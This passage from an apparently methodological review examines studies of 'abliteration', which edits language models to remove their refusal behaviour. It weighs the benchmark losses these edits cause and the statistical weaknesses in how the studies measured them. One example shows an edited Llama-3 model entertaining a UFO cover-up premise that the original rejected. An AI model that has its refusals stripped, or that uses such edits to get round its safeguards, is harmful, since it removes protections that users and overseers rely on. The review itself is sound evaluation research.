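|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 |
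| WinoGrande | Working out what a word in a sentence refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 8 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 | 7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 |

Except on TruthfulQA, the paper describes most of the differences as indistinguishable from noise. The two exceptions it names are Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. The other models' scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original models' scores.

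This is fairly good evidence that the edit rarely does serious damage on these tests, but weaker evidence that capability is intact, because a 99% interval is wide enough to hide small losses. For a GSM8K score near 50%, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side, so if a model's true accuracy had dropped by three points, its score would probably still fall inside the interval.

Losses also outnumbered gains across MMLU, ARC, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Of the 52 changes, 36 were losses and 15 were gains, and the average change was −0.4 points. The 52 results are not independent, since related models answered the same questions, but they fit a small real loss better than no loss.

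Arditi and colleagues also measured how well each edited model predicted the original model's answers to 100 harmless instructions, which is close to the teacher-forced divergence described earlier. The loss (the average of −log p per token) rose most in Yi 34B, by 0.068, and third most in Qwen 7B, by 0.036. These two models also had the clearest drops in benchmark scores.

### Does TruthfulQA measure ability or caution?

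TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular falsehood as the answer. Scores fell for all 13 models, which is unlikely to be chance, but it isn't clear that the models lost any ability. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark has categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

One published example comes from Llama-3 8B. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model rejected the premise. The edited model also wrote that there was no definitive proof, but then suggested why a government might hide the truth. It still produced the relevant fact but no longer used it to correct the question, which looks more like a loss of caution than a loss of knowledge.

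One example can't explain a lower score on a whole benchmark, however. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's refusals lowered its TruthfulQA score. Fine-tuning is a different operation from removing a direction, so the common factor may well be the loss of refusal. A direct test would be to ask both models about the same facts in neutral words, such as whether any UFO is known to be an alien ship. If the edited model did as well as the original on the neutral questions but worse on the leading ones, the edit would have changed the model's caution. A breakdown by category would also help, but the paper gives only the total score.

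An evaluator who wants to know whether an edited model can still do chemistry may be able to ignore the drop in truthful answers. But under either explanation, the drop contradicts the claim that the edit removed refusal and nothing else.

### One large loss and two averages near zero

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports scores before and after editing for three public tools on three models. One tool searches through many candidate edits, and the other two make a single pass. The largest changes, shown here in percentage points, were on GSM8K.

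| Model | Original score | Search-based tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Average | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

A single GSM8K score in this study has a standard error of 1.23 to 1.38 points. Without item-by-item comparisons, the simplest approach is to treat the original and edited models' scores as independent. The standard error of Yi's change is then √(1.25² + 1.38²), or about 1.9 points, and its loss of 18.81 points is ten times as large. The choice of questions can't explain a loss of that size, even allowing for the fact that it is the largest of nine changes. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 points is only 2.3 standard errors, which is not significant after correction for nine comparisons.

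The cause of Yi's loss is less certain. The study scored GSM8K with a strict rule for extracting the final answer, and Singh found that such a rule can reject hundreds of correct answers because of a dollar sign. If the edit changed how the model writes its final answers, formatting could account for some of the 18.81-point loss. But the edited model also lost 1.56 points on MMLU and 1.54 on HellaSwag, both multiple-choice tests, and each loss is more than 2.5 standard errors. At least some of the damage therefore probably goes beyond formatting. Rescoring the responses with a lenient rule would show how much of the GSM8K loss is due to formatting.

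The two averages near zero are much weaker evidence than they look. Tool A's average of −0.13 combines two losses of about one point with a gain of one and a half. Treating the scores and the models as independent gives 95% intervals of about −2.3 to +2.0 points for tool A and −2.4 to +1.9 for tool B, so both results are compatible with a two-point loss.

Pairing each model's answers before and after the removal, problem by problem, could narrow these intervals a great deal. A fall of 0.23 points is a net loss of three problems out of 1,319, but the scores alone don't show whether only three answers changed or hundreds did. Pairing would not help with a claim about models in general, because only three models were tested. For that claim, a t-interval based on tool A's three score changes runs from −3.7 to +3.4 points.

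An edit that changed almost nothing would also leave the GSM8K score almost unchanged. Young's main results include refusal rates only for the search-based tool, so they don't show how much the other two tools' edits changed refusal. Those two tools' small losses are therefore weak evidence that removing refusal is harmless.

Young concludes that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to these edits, and suggests that it may overlap with refusal inside the model. The evidence for this comes largely from the search-based tool's edit of Yi. Without that edit, the tool's average loss falls from 7.81 points to 2.31. The study also didn't test random-direction edits, which might have harmed mathematics just as much at the same dose.

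### Forty-two edits in 2026

Young's November 2026 study is much larger, covering 42 edits of ten original models with five benchmarks for each. The average of the five scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The change was within one point of zero for 32 edits. Five edits lost between one and two points, and another five, made from only three of the ten original models, lost more than two.

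The averages hide larger changes on single benchmarks. The figures below are again in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Items | Average change over 42 edits | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | −0.6 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | 500 | −0.2 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | −0.2 | −3.7 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.3 | −6.7 | +4.9 |
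| MBPP | 500 | −1.3 | −13.2 | +1.6 |

The worst average, −4.2, comes mostly from programming. After one edit, OLMo-2-32B solved 66 fewer of the 500 MBPP problems. That loss is more than four standard errors even without pairing, and it would remain significant after correction for all 210 comparisons. The next largest loss, 8.4 points, was also on MBPP, after an edit of Gemma-4-31B. It is about 2.8 standard errors, and roughly one comparison in 210 would be that far from zero by chance. A paired test might well confirm it.

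Young treats differences of one or two points as noise, because the standard error of a single score is between 0.7 and 3.9 points. This is sensible caution about small changes, but it doesn't establish a margin within which capability can be called intact, because a real loss of two points would look the same as noise of that size.

If churn was 11% on every benchmark, as in the earlier examples, the average of the five changes would have a standard error of about 0.75 points, and 29 of the 42 edits would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points. But on GSM8K, IFEval, HumanEval and MBPP taken separately, no edit could pass at that margin, even with an unchanged score, because these benchmarks have too few items. So there is reasonable support for the claim that most of these edits do little harm on average, but much less for the claim that any one of them left programming or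 mathematics intact. The true churn could be higher or lower, which would change both results.

Losses can also be larger than the range from −4.2 to +0.9 suggests, because it leaves out four further edits that Young adjusted for a feature of some models' architecture. Two of these edits lowered average scores by 8.1 and 21.4 points. The comparison also has a small flaw for two of the ten original models, which were tested with a different version of the evaluation script than their edited counterparts.

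### Two related experiments

The paired MMMU comparison by Suresh and colleagues, from October 2026, is better designed for detecting small changes. On its 650 items, one model got three fewer right with the intervention than without it, and the other two models each got two more right. If the first model's 95% interval for the change, from −1.38 to +0.46 points, came from the usual paired formula, only about nine items (1.4%) switched between right and wrong. So few switches would explain how 650 items could rule out a two-point loss.

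However, the intervention pushed the models towards refusing questions that could not be answered from an image. A small push towards refusal may have quite different side effects from removing a direction completely, so the result shows the value of pairing but not that removing refusal is harmless.

Cristofano's paper from January 2026 removed refusal but measured perplexity on mathematics and programming texts instead of task accuracy. A change in perplexity doesn't convert into a number of problems solved, so nobody can compare the paper's results with a margin in percentage points or with the losses in the other studies.

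### The checklist

The table applies the six questions to the three studies that removed refusal and measured task accuracy.

| | Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Young, December 2025 | Young, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Not reported; uses the originals' 99% intervals | Not reported; labels changes by size | None; treats 1–2 points as noise |
| Item-by-item comparison | Not reported | Not reported | Only for the four further edits |
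| Number of items | 400 for TinyHellaSwag; others not stated | Not stated, but gives standard errors | 164 to 1,000 per benchmark |
| Null controls on capability | Not reported | Not reported | None among the 74 models |
| Repeated edits | Not reported | None; single runs | Ten of the 42, on the two smallest originals |
| Results for each item | Reports totals; code released | States that raw benchmark outputs are archived | Released for refusal; capability not listed |

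All three studies also lack null controls. The 74 models in the November 2026 study are originals, edits meant to remove refusal, and repeats of such edits. None was edited using a random direction or one computed from shuffled labels. These studies can therefore show that an edited model lost accuracy, but not whether the refusal direction contributed to the loss.

Some of the other gaps would be easy to fill. The benchmark software already scores each item, so researchers with stored outputs could publish the discordant counts without running a model again. Young released 38 of the 42 edited models from the 2026 study, so anyone with enough computing power could also rerun most of its comparisons.

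### Why some edits cost more than others

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the spread. The four largest losses among the 42 edits were all in programming, which neither of the earlier studies tested. Five of the six benchmarks in the 2024 paper were multiple-choice, a format in which the edit may change the activations less. GSM8K, the only one that required a written solution, had the largest single loss. If Arditi and colleagues had included programming tasks, they might have found more damage, though the older models could also have been less affected.

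The effect also depends on the original model, but the studies don't show which of its features are responsible. Size alone is a poor explanation. In the 2024 results, Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, while the 1.8-billion-parameter version lost 0.3 and the 72-billion-parameter version gained 0.8. In Young's 2026 study, all four editing methods lowered the average score of OLMo-2-32B, by 1.1 to 4.2 points. The same four methods raised the average score of its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

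Those four gains are not independent evidence, because they come mostly from HumanEval, where all four edited models are compared with the original's single score of 87.2%. If the original narrowly failed a few problems it could have solved, all four would look better by comparison. The same problem affects the losses in OLMo-2-32B. Running each original model a second time would show how much this matters.

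GSM8K changes ranged from −18.81 to +1.51 points in Young's 2025 study but only from −4.0 to +1.2 in Young's 2026 study. Scoring could account for some of this difference, because the first study used the strict extraction rule and the second a flexible one. The first also ran its benchmarks on models compressed to 8 bits, while the second used the uncompressed models that it had edited. Editing and compressing a model might do more harm together than either does alone, but neither study tested this.

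Edit strength, as measured by first-token divergence, does not explain the capability losses. The edit behind Yi's large loss had a divergence of 0.248, above the 2026 study's limit of 0.1. But in the 2025 study, Mistral-7B had a higher divergence, 0.317, and lost only 0.15 points on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-7B had 0.043 and lost 4.47. First-token divergence also failed to track capability in the 2026 study. A better measure of edit strength might still explain the losses, and the teacher-forced results give some reason to look for one.

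Chance variation between edits is another untested explanation. Young found large differences in refusal between repeated edits, but the main results don't include the corresponding figures for capability. The 13.2-point loss on MBPP could therefore be typical of that method on OLMo-2-32B or the result of one bad edit. The studies also don't cover long tasks. In the 2026 tests, Young turned off the models' reasoning mode and limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so an edit that barely lowered these benchmark scores might do more harm when a model has to work through a problem at length.
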